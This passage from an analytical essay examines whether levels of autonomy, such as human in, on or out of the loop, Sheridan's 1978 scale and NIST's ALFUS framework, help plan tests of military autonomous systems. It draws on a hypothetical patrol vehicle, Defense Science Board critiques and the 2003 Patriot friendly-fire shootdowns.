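The same is true of retesting after a change. The directive defines an operating state as a variable, or set of variables, that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix describes how the system can move between states. Suppose engineers add a night mode to the patrol vehicle after its first operational test, with the headlights off and a thermal camera on. If the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation requires it, the team must run extra tests of how the vehicle behaves in that state. If the engineers also change the conditions for switching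 from patrolling to tracking a person, the team may have to repeat operational testing on the whole system. The vehicle remains semi-autonomous because the operator still approves every shot, so a planner who watched only for changes of category would have scheduled no new tests.

The review can still affect testing indirectly. Before formal development, the three officials must verify that the programme has plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Before fielding, they must verify that the tests have assessed it under those conditions. A programme manager who expects that scrutiny has a good reason to run more tests than the minimum. The review also adds one small requirement, a demonstration of rapid reprogramming for every weapon reviewed. The general testing rules call for that check only if the weapon uses AI.

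An approved autonomous weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. The Department evidently thinks these changes can justify a new review even when there is no change in who makes the decisions.

There is little public evidence of how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it, and when the outlet reported on the later revision, it was still unclear whether any had.

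The directive requires monitoring after deployment for both categories, so that the military can spot changes that call for further tests. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey measured the projects against a non-binding 2021 memo on responsible AI, some projects were at an early stage, and the sample mixed weapons with other tools, so it doesn't show that anyone broke the directive. Still, the monitoring requirement offers no protection in either category if the people building the systems don't know who will carry it out.

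### The patrol vehicle's test plan from its level alone

Imagine a planner who has the guidebook's mapping and a form that gives the arrangement for each of the vehicle's functions, but nothing else. The planner could draw up this much of a test plan:

| Function | Arrangement | What to test | Suggested setting | What the level leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing targets and firing | Human in the loop | Whether the screen explains each proposal and the operator makes an informed choice | Often simulated or controlled | How many proposals should be wrong, how many operators take part, how many wrong approvals are acceptable |
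| Driving | Human on the loop | Whether the vehicle detects trouble and alerts the supervisor, and whether he responds effectively | Often simulated or controlled | Which faults to introduce, how often to repeat them, how late is too late |
| Detecting objects | Close to human out of the loop | Whether the detector works reliably, accurately and within the commander's intent | Possibly more realistic and changing | Which weather, terrain and disguises to include, how many images to use, how many missed people are acceptable |

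This is a reasonable start that would at least ensure the team examines the approval screen, but it has large gaps. It would not lead the planner to test the brakes or to check that the gun stays locked when the radio link drops. It also omits cyber attacks, although the directive requires tests against them in both weapon categories. The suggested settings are doubtful for driving, given the limits of simulated mud.

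If engineers then remove the approval button and leave a supervisor who can stop the gun, firing needs tests of alerts and of the supervisor's reactions but no longer needs trials of the approval screen. The guidebook's mapping is less useful for deciding which tests to keep. In both categories, the directive requires an understandable interface, clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, so the team still has to test the new screen even though nobody has to approve anything.

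The items in the last column largely determine how much the testing costs. Operators will probably stay alert if half the proposals in a trial are wrong, but if only one in 100 is wrong, they may start pressing the button out of habit, which is the fault the trial should reveal. The gun has a human in the loop in both trials, so the planner can't use the level to choose the mix of right and wrong proposals.

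The number of trials depends on how rare an error the team wants to rule out. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that operators approve fewer than one in 100 of the wrong proposals. If each decision is independent and no one makes a mistake during the test, the team needs 299 wrong proposals, because operators with a true error rate of one in 100 would have just under a 5% chance of rejecting all 299. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 wrong proposals. If only one proposal in 100 is wrong, operators would have to review about 30,000 proposals to meet the first target, or roughly 500 hours of work at one a minute. The second target would take about 5,000 hours.

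Someone must also decide whether one wrong approval in 100 is acceptable. For weapons that need senior review, the Department's directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so the pass mark comes from an assessment of risk. If engineers replaced the patrol vehicle's gun with a loudspeaker that ordered people to leave, and kept the approval button, a human would still be in the loop. But one wrong approval in 100 would then mean that the vehicle occasionally told a maintenance worker to leave, and a base commander might accept that.

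## Can one level describe a whole system?

The planner in the previous example had a form that gave the arrangement for each of the patrol vehicle's functions. The gun, the driving and the object detector all had different arrangements, so if the form had given a single level for the whole vehicle, the planner would have had to guess which function it described.

The best-known attack on levels of autonomy, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), starts from this difficulty and advises the Pentagon to abandon them. The Board's task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them of little help to designers. The Board argued that a mission consists of many functions, some running at once and others in sequence, and that the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change during the mission. It complained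 that levels wrongly suggest that autonomy comes in separate steps and that a class of vehicles can stay on one step for a whole mission. The Board also thought that levels drew designers' attention to the computer and away from how well the computer and its operator worked together.

The Board partly blamed people who had misread Thomas Sheridan's scale. In its view, the scale was a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are sharing the work at a given time, but military planners had treated it as a series of steps in developing vehicles, each harder to reach than the last. This is a fair defence of the 1978 list, because the list rates a single decision. The Board's objection therefore applies most strongly to scales that rate whole vehicles, such as the four levels in the 2011 roadmap, and hardly applies to PACT, the British cockpit scheme, which sets a level for each task.

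The Board relied mostly on its members' judgement. It blamed roadmaps based on levels for brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions and fail in others, but in arguing against levels it didn't name a programme that failed for this reason. It also wrote mainly about design, and levels could still help testers decide what to check even if they are a poor guide to design.

### The Board's three views

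The Board proposed replacing levels with a framework that looks at a system in three ways.

The first view covers the people who use the system at each rank, or "cognitive echelon" in the Board's terms. A vehicle operator steers and watches the sensors, a section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies. At each echelon, designers decide which jobs the computer will do, which the person will do and which they will share. For the patrol vehicle, this view would include an officer missing from all three loop arrangements, the one who decides when the gun may be used at all.

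The second view follows the mission over time, from initiation through implementation to termination. The Board found that most work on autonomy had gone into the routine middle of missions, such as flying a planned route. The patrol vehicle also has to load its route and limits before it leaves, and return with a loaded gun at the end. A person might well take over some functions in those phases.

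The third view covers five trade-offs that designers make, whether they realise it or not. For example, the Board reported that the US military had planned for 20 drone patrols but came to want 85 around the clock, and that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol. It also said the extra data from the Predator drone had required 30% more analysts, but only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

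A tester could turn the Board's trade-offs into a list of tests, though the Board did not make one itself. The last column of this table applies the trade-offs to the patrol vehicle.

| Trade-off | What can go wrong | A possible test of the patrol vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in expected conditions, or resilience in others | The system breaks down when something surprises it | Block two roads at once |
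| Efficiency, or thoroughness | The system keeps following a plan that no longer fits | Lock a gate after the vehicle has chosen its route |
| Central control, or distributed control | Coordination takes too much effort | Give one supervisor four vehicles and record when he falls behind |
| A local view, or a wide one | Too much data slows decisions | Send the operator 20 alerts, only one of which shows a cut fence |
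| Short-term goals, or long-term ones | People and machines stop working together well | Stage a minor disturbance that draws the vehicle away from a gate it must guard |

A planner who knew only that a human was in the loop would have little reason to think of most of these tests. But the framework still leaves the planner with many cases to cover. Three echelons and three phases give nine for each function, or 36 for the vehicle's four functions, before anyone considers the trade-offs. The Board offered the framework as a starting point for the Pentagon to refine.

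The Pentagon partly took up the idea. In a briefing, its Autonomy COI (2015), a "community of interest" for autonomy research, repeated the advice to adopt the three-part framework. But ten years later, the Department of Defense still called its three arrangements "levels of human interaction" in the guidebook on testing autonomous systems.

### The Board's advice on testing

The Board's own section on testing begins with the effect of a rising "level of autonomy", but the Board used the phrase loosely to mean that a machine has more freedom to choose its actions. It didn't assign ranks or attach a test to each rank.

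Traditionally, testers repeat a fixed procedure, measure the response and compare it with the specification. They might check that the patrol vehicle drives from the main gate to the eastern fence by the northern road in 10 minutes. The Board argued that this works badly when a system can choose between several good ways of doing a job. If the northern road is flooded, a vehicle that takes the southern road and arrives in 12 minutes fails the test even though it has done its job. Testers should therefore judge whether the system achieves the goal of the mission, and let it change its plan.

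Testers also need to know whether the system succeeded for good reasons. The Board wanted test teams to build models that predict what a system will do, with an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. Its example was Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and gave a confidence level with each answer. A model might predict a 95% chance that the patrol vehicle will avoid the flooded road. If the vehicle drives into the water, the testers know immediately that they have misunderstood something and can check its records to see what it sensed.

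In 2012, test ranges typically kept an uncrewed system safe by confining it to an area based on a scripted path. If the system left the path, the range often aborted the test, and in many cases the termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. A range that enforced this rule strictly could destroy a vehicle because it took a sensible detour. The Board preferred safety limits based on the risk to people and property, but noted that these require good models of how the system behaves, which testers mostly lacked.

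The Board said its framework provides the foundation for planning such tests, but it did not explain how to get from the three views to a particular test. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), the two chairs' slides on the work, gives slightly more guidance. It recommends expanding the test environment to include indirect users, such as higher command, as well as the people at the controls. For the patrol vehicle, a team could have the commander forbid shooting in one sector halfway through a trial, then measure how long the order takes to reach the operator and the software.

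### What is lost inside a category

The Board described autonomy as a continuum that runs from complete human control to delegation of many functions under high-level supervision. Miller (2017) made a related objection in a reply to David Kaber, who co-developed the ten-level taxonomy based on four roles. Miller argued that relationships between people and automation form a continuous space with many dimensions. A scale of levels divides this space into blocks, and anyone who uses the scale claims that everything in a block can be treated alike. In the same exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, went further and challenged the belief that levels are useful for designing and operating highly automated systems.

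Miller's counterexample is an ordinary e-mail filter. It might delete one message, move a second to a junk folder where the user can find it, and deliver a third with a warning. The user has no control over the first decision, can reverse the second, and makes the third alone, so no single level describes the filter well. Miller argued that the same problem arises even if the level applies only to one stage of information processing within one component. The four separate ratings that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed would reduce the loss of detail but wouldn't eliminate it.

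The patrol vehicle's object detector works somewhat like the filter. Suppose it scores every object between 0 and 1 for how much it looks like a person, and marks those above a threshold. Of 100 people who cross the camera's view, it marks 90 with the threshold at 0.5 and 70 with the threshold at 0.8. An engineer who raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 to reduce false alarms therefore keeps another 20 people off the operator's screen. As with the vehicle's night mode, the arrangement stays the same, so the level gives no reason to run new tests.

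The time a supervisor has to intervene can matter as much as the threshold. One supervisor might have 20 seconds to stop the vehicle and another only two. Both are on the loop, but the second will rarely be able to act in time, so the team should test that vehicle's software almost as if it had no supervisor.

Testers can't do without categories. They divide weather into dry, wet and snowy, although rain varies continuously, because they can't run a trial for every amount of rain. A category can therefore lose detail and still be useful for planning tests, as long as the systems in it need the same tests. The two supervisors' vehicles don't, but a planner could fix that by splitting "on the loop" according to how long the supervisor has to react. It is harder to see how the scale could stay usable if the planner kept adding such splits for alarms, thresholds and workloads.

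### Combinations and handovers

Giving each function its own level answers the objection that a single level can't describe the vehicle, but it also greatly increases the number of possible cases. The patrol vehicle has four functions, and each could have a human in, on or out of the loop, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations.

A single label for the vehicle would hide most of the differences among the 81 combinations. If officials labeled the vehicle by whichever function involves people least, only the combination in which all four functions need approval would count as human in the loop. Another 15 would count as human on the loop, and the remaining 65 as human out of the loop. Those 65 would include both the vehicle as designed, because of its object detector, and a version that fired without asking anyone. If officials looked only at firing, as the Pentagon's weapons directive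 roughly does, they would get three groups of 27. The label would then distinguish those two vehicles, but not a version that needs approval for every turn from one that drives unwatched.

Functions can also change arrangement during a patrol. Each function has six possible handovers, since it can start in any of the three arrangements and move to either of the other two, so the four functions have 24 between them. While one function changes, the other three could be in any of 27 combinations, which gives 24 × 27, or 648, cases in which one function changes at a time. Running each case once, at half an hour per run, would take 324 hours, and a single run of each case would give little evidence of how often a handover fails.

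These figures leave out manual control, in which a person does the job without a recommendation from the machine. If every function could also run manually, there would be 256 combinations and 12 handovers per function.

In practice, engineers would rule out most cases. If the vehicle's design guarantees that target proposals and firing always have a human in the loop, only driving and detection can change, leaving 36 of the 648 cases. But the team has to test that guarantee, for example by cutting the power or restarting the software during an approval to see whether the gun can fire without approval. The team could use a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, to decide which remaining cases matter most. This analysis can also expose faulty handovers.

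Handovers need their own tests because a vehicle can work well in both arrangements and still fail while switching between them. Suppose the radio link drops while the vehicle is patrolling. The supervisor can no longer stop it, so its driving has moved from human on the loop to human out of the loop without anyone deciding that it should. When the link returns two minutes later, the supervisor can stop the vehicle again, but he doesn't know where it is or what is in front of it. If he needs 12 seconds to find out, a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels 60 metres before he can supervise it properly.

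To measure those 12 seconds, the team needs a trial in which the link drops and comes back. A normal trial with a human on the loop wouldn't measure them because the supervisor would have been watching from the start, and a trial with a human out of the loop has no supervisor.

The risks of a handover also depend on its direction. When a machine gives control to a person, the main risk is that she isn't ready. A person who gives control to a machine may lose track of what it is now allowed to do. Suppose a commander lets the patrol vehicle take detours without permission, starting at midnight. A supervisor who missed the order might see the vehicle approach a ditch and wait for a permission request that it no longer has to send.

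The Department of Defense's guidebook allows one system to use all three arrangements. The department singles out the handover from human out of the loop to human in the loop at a critical moment as potentially key to whether a system is trustworthy. The Defense Science Board made the broader point that functions can be at different levels simultaneously, which matters for staffing. If one person on the night shift both supervises the driving and approves shots, each function keeps its usual arrangement, but she may have to deal with a ditch and a target at once. Testing the functions separately, even with the guidebook's recommended tests for each arrangement, could miss that problem.

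### Scores on several dimensions

If one number leaves out too much about a system, several might describe it better. The best-known attempt to use several is the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An informal cross-government working group began it in 2003. Contributors included engineers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and defence companies. One of them, Bruce Clough, had revised the Air Force's own autonomy scale.

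ALFUS describes an uncrewed system along three axes:

- **Mission complexity:** how hard the job is, including how many subtasks it has and how much coordination it takes.
- **Environmental complexity:** how hard the surroundings are, including terrain, weather, moving objects and enemy interference.
- **Human independence:** how little the system relies on people, including how often an operator has to step in.

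Each axis has its own metrics. Evaluators break a mission into tasks, score them on these metrics, and combine the scores into a result for each axis, giving more weight to the metrics they consider more important. They can then summarise the three results as one level. ALFUS calls this level "contextual autonomous capability", because it applies to a system doing a particular mission in a particular environment. NIST intended the framework to cover anything from the behaviour of a single subsystem to a joint mission with many vehicles.

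The last step, combining the axes, brings back the problem that ALFUS was supposed to solve. Suppose two systems have scores out of 10 and evaluators weight the axes equally.

| System | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that sort and move ammunition in an indoor depot | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A vehicle that carries water up one mountain track | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

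The depot robots and the water carrier both average 5, but a sensible test team would test them differently. For the depot robots, it would probably concentrate on simulation, running thousands of combinations of orders, delays and breakdowns to see whether the robots block one another or send the wrong shells. Long live trials would add less because the floor is flat and the lighting never changes. The water carrier's task is simple, but the team would want live trials in mud, fog and snow, and component tests of its sensors in the same conditions. The team could use the three separate scores to help make these choices, but not the average alone.

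Unequal weights would give the two systems different scores, but this wouldn't help because their order would depend on the weights chosen. If mission complexity counts double, the depot robots score 5.75 and the water carrier 4.25. If environmental complexity counts double instead, the scores are reversed.

Even a separate score for each axis can hide differences between functions. Suppose the patrol vehicle gets 9 for human independence in driving and 1 in firing, and another vehicle gets the reverse. Both average 5 on that axis, although the second fires its gun with hardly any human involvement. Evaluators could avoid this by scoring each function separately, since ALFUS allows scores for subsystems. The patrol vehicle would then have 12 scores instead of three, which would still fit on one page for a planner to read.

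roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels*, an online reference text, lists several drawbacks that prevent evaluators from applying ALFUS directly. It gives them no way to test every possible mission, the scoring is partly subjective, and some metrics depend on one another. The last of these can distort an average badly. If the patrol vehicle moves from a paved road into a forest, its environmental complexity might rise from 2 to 5. Its operator might also have to step in more often, lowering human independence from 8 to 5. With mission complexity unchanged at 5, the average is 5 in both places, even though the vehicle needs new terrain tests and the operator needs new workload tests.

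### The Army's scores

Researchers, including engineers from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, tried to avoid having to score every mission. Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011), in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level*, wanted to rate an uncrewed ground vehicle apart from any mission or environment, and called the result its "non-contextual autonomous potential". Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013), in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, extended the approach to uncrewed systems in general. Evaluators run developmental and component tests on each part of the system's architecture, then combine the results into a single number meant to describe how capable the system is at its level of autonomy.

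One clear advantage of this score over ALFUS is that evaluators can calculate it without staging a full mission. It also separates a system's level of autonomy from its performance. According to roboticlab.eu, a system that fails its mission completely, but does so autonomously, still operates at the same level. This is a sensible way to define autonomy, but it means that test teams can't treat a high level as evidence that a system performs well.

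Testers also have to run many component tests to calculate the score, so they can't use it to decide which of those tests to run first. It might help them choose later tests if it came with the results for each component. A vehicle with poor sensors and an excellent route planner would need different field trials from one with the opposite strengths, and a single score can't distinguish them any better than the ALFUS average could.

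A few years later the group brought context back in with *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (Durst, Gray and colleagues, 2014), which proposed a second score, "mission performance potential". This score predicts how well a system could do on a given mission at a given level of autonomy. The method assumes that the same system may do well on one mission and badly on another, and that performance can fall as autonomy rises. For example, the patrol vehicle might follow the perimeter road more smoothly without a supervisor but search a car park less thoroughly.

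The researchers calculated the score for a drone tracking a target and compared it with field tests of the same drone. In principle, its predictions make it the most useful of these scores for test planning. If they were reliable, a team could spend its limited field time on the missions with the worst or least certain predicted results. But one drone on one type of mission isn't enough to show that they are reliable, and the researchers used the comparison to check the score, not to decide which tests the drone needed. Durst and colleagues also noted that no single measure of autonomy had yet been validated and adopted.

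### Levels from observed behaviour

Pittman's 2024 proposal estimates a system's level of autonomy by comparing its actions with a human's. This requires a table of human behaviour for each kind of action. For a turn, the table would include direction, speed, duration and angle. A table for cars wouldn't work for drones. The proposal is theoretical, and Pittman reported no trial of it.

For a test team, the method's biggest weakness is how it records behaviour. The algorithm records an action only if it appears in the human table. If the patrol vehicle drove in tight circles and the table had no entry for circling, the algorithm would leave the circling out of its calculation. Yet the Pentagon's weapons directive requires testers to look for unexpected behaviour. Another weakness is that this method, too, produces a single number.

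### Has anyone used these scores to choose tests?

There is little public evidence that a test team has ever chosen its tests from a multi-dimensional autonomy score. NIST published a volume of metrics, and the ALFUS group worked with the Army's Future Combat System programme, so the framework was not purely academic. But its stated purposes were to provide common terms for writing requirements and tools for evaluating systems. Its clearest success was in terminology, since several other standards for uncrewed systems adopted or referred to an earlier version. A planner who used the three axes as a checklist would probably write a better plan than one who had only a single level, but the checklist would not require scoring the system.

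Pittman credits part of his method to Wolschke and colleagues, who worked on choosing tests. They thought that as vehicles became more autonomous, their goals and capabilities were no longer a sufficient basis for writing test cases. They instead generated test cases directly from observed behaviour, without needing an autonomy level. Pittman adapted their comparison of actions to calculate one.

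## Do levels confuse automating a task with handing over a decision?

Even if every function had its own level, critics of levels would still object that a level can rise either because the machine does more of the work or because someone has given it more authority to act, and that these don't always go together. The patrol vehicle's software does nearly all the work of choosing a target, but the approval button leaves the decision to the operator. A gun wired to a tripwire does almost no work and can't tell a soldier from a deer, yet it fires without anyone's approval.

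The two weapons need different tests. For the patrol vehicle, testers must measure how well the software picks targets and how well the operator catches its mistakes. The tripwire gun has no software, so they would check what else could pull the wire and whether the crew can reliably disarm the gun before a friendly patrol walks past. On Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, the patrol vehicle's firing is at level 5, while the tripwire gun is at level 7 or above because nobody can stop it once something pulls the wire. A planner who took a higher level to mean a more sophisticated machine would wrongly schedule a long series of software tests for the tripwire gun.

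### Where the 1978 scale moves from work to authority

Each step up Sheridan and Verplank's scale mainly changes how much work the computer does, what it is allowed to do, or what the person finds out.

| Step | What changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The computer works out the options | Work |
| 2 to 3 | It suggests one of them | Work |
| 3 to 4 | It selects an action, which the person may or may not do | Work |
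| 4 to 5 | It carries out the action if the person approves | Work |
| 5 to 6 | It acts unless the person stops it | Authority |
| 6 to 7 | The person no longer gets a chance to stop it | Authority |
| 7 to 8 | It reports only if the person asks | Reporting |
| 8 to 9 | It decides whether to report | Reporting |
| 9 to 10 | It decides whether to do the job at all | Authority |

The levels are in a fairly sensible order, and anyone with the list can tell what each one means. But the order is based on the assumption that a machine takes over the work before it is given any authority. The tripwire gun has the authority to fire but does none of that work, so its level greatly overstates what it can do.

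The word "selects" is also confusing. The computer selects an action at levels 4, 5 and 6, but at levels 4 and 5 its selection is only a proposal. The same targeting software could therefore be at any of the three levels. At level 4 the operator would see its choice and fire the gun herself, at level 5 she would press the approval button, and at level 6 the gun would fire if she did nothing. Testers could reuse their measurements of how often the software picks the wrong target, but they would need new trials of the operator for each level. The Pentagon's weapons directive also uses "select" for the decision to engage, so in the patrol vehicle the software selects the target according to the 1978 scale, but the operator does according to the directive.

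Sheridan doesn't deserve all the blame for this. In a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he explained that the levels were meant to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not, and that the original paper was never intended to guide design. He also knew that having less work did not always mean having less responsibility. *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a National Research Council chapter he co-wrote, described the growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

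### Two official definitions

The Department of Defense's two official definitions of autonomy differ on this point. Its guidebook defines autonomy as delegating a task, whereas its manual on operational testing requires authority to make decisions.

Suppose army engineers use a drone to map a minefield. An officer sets the search pattern in advance. The drone flies the pattern on its own, correcting for gusts, while a machine-learning model marks objects that look like mines. The officer then uses the map to decide where to clear a lane. The drone is autonomous by the guidebook's definition, because the engineers have delegated the mapping to it, but it is probably only AI-enabled by the manual's definition, because the officer decides where the drone flies and where the troops will walk.

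The manual doesn't specify which decisions count, so two careful test teams could classify the drone differently. One team could count marking an object as a mine, or leaving it unmarked, as a decision. By that reading, almost any software that sorts images has the authority to make decisions, and the manual's definition becomes about as broad as the guidebook's.

The disagreement has limited effect on operational testing because the manual applies to AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones. It would therefore cover the desktop program that proposes artillery targets, which the guidebook leaves out. For both kinds of system, the Department requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The drone's officer, for example,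 needs to realise when the model has stopped marking mines because heavy rain has covered them in mud, so a team might check this whether or not the drone is called autonomous.

### Capability and freedom

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues developed the objection in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), in response to the Defense Science Board's 2012 report. They argued that autonomy has two everyday meanings, self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine can have either without the other.

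Self-sufficiency differs a little from task automation, because a machine can do all of a job but do it badly. The patrol vehicle's detector does all the detecting in both fog and sunshine, but it may work well enough to be self-sufficient only in sunshine.

Bradshaw and colleagues described two mismatches between a machine's capabilities and its freedom to act. Over-trust means giving a machine more freedom than its capabilities justify, and under-reliance means giving it less. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged because a failure would have been so costly. That may have been reasonable, since nobody could go and free a stuck rover, but it left some of the rovers' abilities unused.

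A test team could look for over-trust and under-reliance by measuring the machine's capability in each condition and comparing it with what the machine is allowed to do there. Suppose the patrol vehicle's detector finds 95% of people in clear weather and 60% in fog, but the vehicle may patrol without a human lookout in both. The team has probably found over-trust. If the vehicle makes 1,000 turns in daylight without an error but the supervisor still has to approve each one, the team may have found under-reliance. The level would cover only what the vehicle is allowed to do, so the team would have to measure capability separately.

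Bradshaw and colleagues listed seven objections to levels. The most useful one for testers is that levels don't form a consistent order. For example, it isn't clear whether a capable but closely controlled machine has a higher level than an incompetent one that is free to act. Some of the others matter less here, such as the complaint that levels give designers too little guidance, which Sheridan had never promised. The essay argues from concepts and examples and doesn't compare test plans made with and without levels.

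They also argued that automating a task changes what is left for people to do. A household robot may do the chores alone, but its owner now has to set its goals and monitor its progress. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) applied this to the armed forces in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*. They rejected the beliefs that automation reduces the need for staff and that operators need less training, partly because operators take on the extra work of monitoring. A test team checking a claimed saving in staff would therefore have to measure the whole crew's working time. If the patrol vehicle replaces four guards but needs a supervisor, an operator and two technicians, it has changed the work without reducing the number of staff.

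### What the person and the machine need from each other

Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote both of those articles, worked with colleagues on an alternative called coactive design. They asked how the person and the machine depend on each other, instead of only dividing the jobs between them. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, team members must be able to observe, understand and predict what the others are doing, and a machine must respond when a person redirects it. Sometimes the person and the machine work so closely together on a task that looking for a handover makes little sense.

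A tester could apply this approach to the patrol vehicle by listing what each side needs and then withholding it.

| Shared job | What the person needs from the machine | What the machine needs from the person | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the fence | A warning that fog has shortened the camera's range | Notice that a repair crew is coming | Send an unannounced repair crew to the fence in fog |
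| Driving | The planned route, early enough to object | News of closed roads | Close a road and tell only the supervisor |
| Approving a shot | The reasons for the proposal | A rejection that the software can record | Reject a target and see whether the software proposes the same man a minute later |

A planner working from the guidebook's advice for a human in the loop could easily miss the last test. The advice covers whether the screen gives the operator what she needs to decide, but not what happens to her decision afterwards. An operator who has to reject the same maintenance worker nine times might approve him by mistake on the tenth.

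The drawback is that the list can become very long, whereas a level produces a short one. Every function has dependencies, many of them trivial, and the approach Bradshaw and colleagues described has no rule for choosing which to test when there is only a week on the range.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar and computers to identify aircraft and missiles, and it fires guided interceptors to shoot them down. The Army acknowledged in 2004 that Patriot units had shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado during the invasion of Iraq the year before, killing three people. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, but no one was hurt. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) uses the Patriot shootdowns as a case study of what mistaken beliefs about automation can lead to.

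The Defense Science Board (2005) published a short summary and kept the full report classified. The Board judged Patriot a substantial success in its assigned job in Iraq, defending against ballistic missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. The system had no general air defence role, but it was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Of the two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down, one was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile.

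John Hawley, a psychologist and former air defence officer who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a personal account for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the system has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode. Judging by the names, a person has to authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while the system can begin one itself in automatic mode. That would roughly be the difference between levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale. The Board described the operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic", but it didn't specify in its summary which mode each battery was using when it fired.

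Even a crew with the formal right to hold fire would have had little basis for refusing to shoot. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displayed the computers' conclusions as icons. An operator who saw a missile icon therefore needed another source of information to discover that it was wrong. The coded signals that identify friendly aircraft should have provided this, but the Board found that the equipment performed very poorly. Other radars could also have helped, but links between air defence systems were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". In some cases even its connection to battalion headquarters was weak.

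The crews' training made it harder still to question the icon. The Board found that operators had been taught to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers controlling Patriot engagements had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had atrophied.

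### What the tests had missed

The Board didn't review Patriot's test programme in its summary, but its findings suggest where the tests fell short. The identification signals had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. More exercises of the same kind would probably have shown the same fault again.

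The mix of targets is a more likely gap. The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights and there were only nine engagements of enemy missiles.

Whether an operator should trust the software's missile icons depends on the mix of missiles and aircraft it encounters. Suppose the software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. In a test with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 aircraft, it would produce 1,001 missile icons, 1,000 of them correct, and an operator would reasonably learn to trust them. With 4,000 aircraft for every missile, there would be four false icons for each true one, so trusting them would not be sensible, even though the software and the operator's authority were the same as in the test.

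Patriot's true error rate must have been much lower than one in 1,000, which also makes it hard to measure in tests. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. A team would need about 1.5 million independent observations without a fatal mistake to have 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in 500,000. No test range could fly that many aircraft past a battery, so the team would have to rely heavily on simulations that include faulty identification signals.

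The same record can also look acceptable or unacceptable depending on which statistic is used. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which fits two aircraft out of 11 targets. That rate was so high that an Army general requested a separate assessment of human performance. But two aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and a tester who reported only that rate might have passed the system.

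SpaceNews reported that the Board had concluded Patriot was given "too much autonomy". The Board's summary did not use the word "autonomy", and the phrase describes the problem poorly because it covers both the software's classification errors and the crews' limited role in checking them. The Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also said that this would require changes to the software, displays and training. If the Army had only switched every battery from automatic to semi-automatic mode, the level of autonomy would have fallen, but crews would still have been approving the same icons with the same training.

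The Patriot case supports the objection to levels, but imperfectly. Two of the three main shortfalls the Board identified, problems with the identification equipment and the lack of a shared picture of the sky, would have been dangerous at any level of autonomy. The Board also warned that the data were often too limited to establish the exact causes.

### Software that recommends targets

The distinction between automating a task and handing over a decision also matters for newer software that proposes targets to people. A Pentagon official assured Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That assurance was about who makes the decision, and it left open how much of the work of finding and comparing targets the software does and how closely anyone checks that work.

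Suppose the desktop program proposes 120 artillery targets an hour to one officer, which gives her 30 seconds for each. She can reject any of them, and the level of autonomy is the same as if she had half an hour for each. If checking a target properly takes four minutes, she can check 15 an hour. She has to approve the other 105 on trust, reject them unchecked or let them wait.

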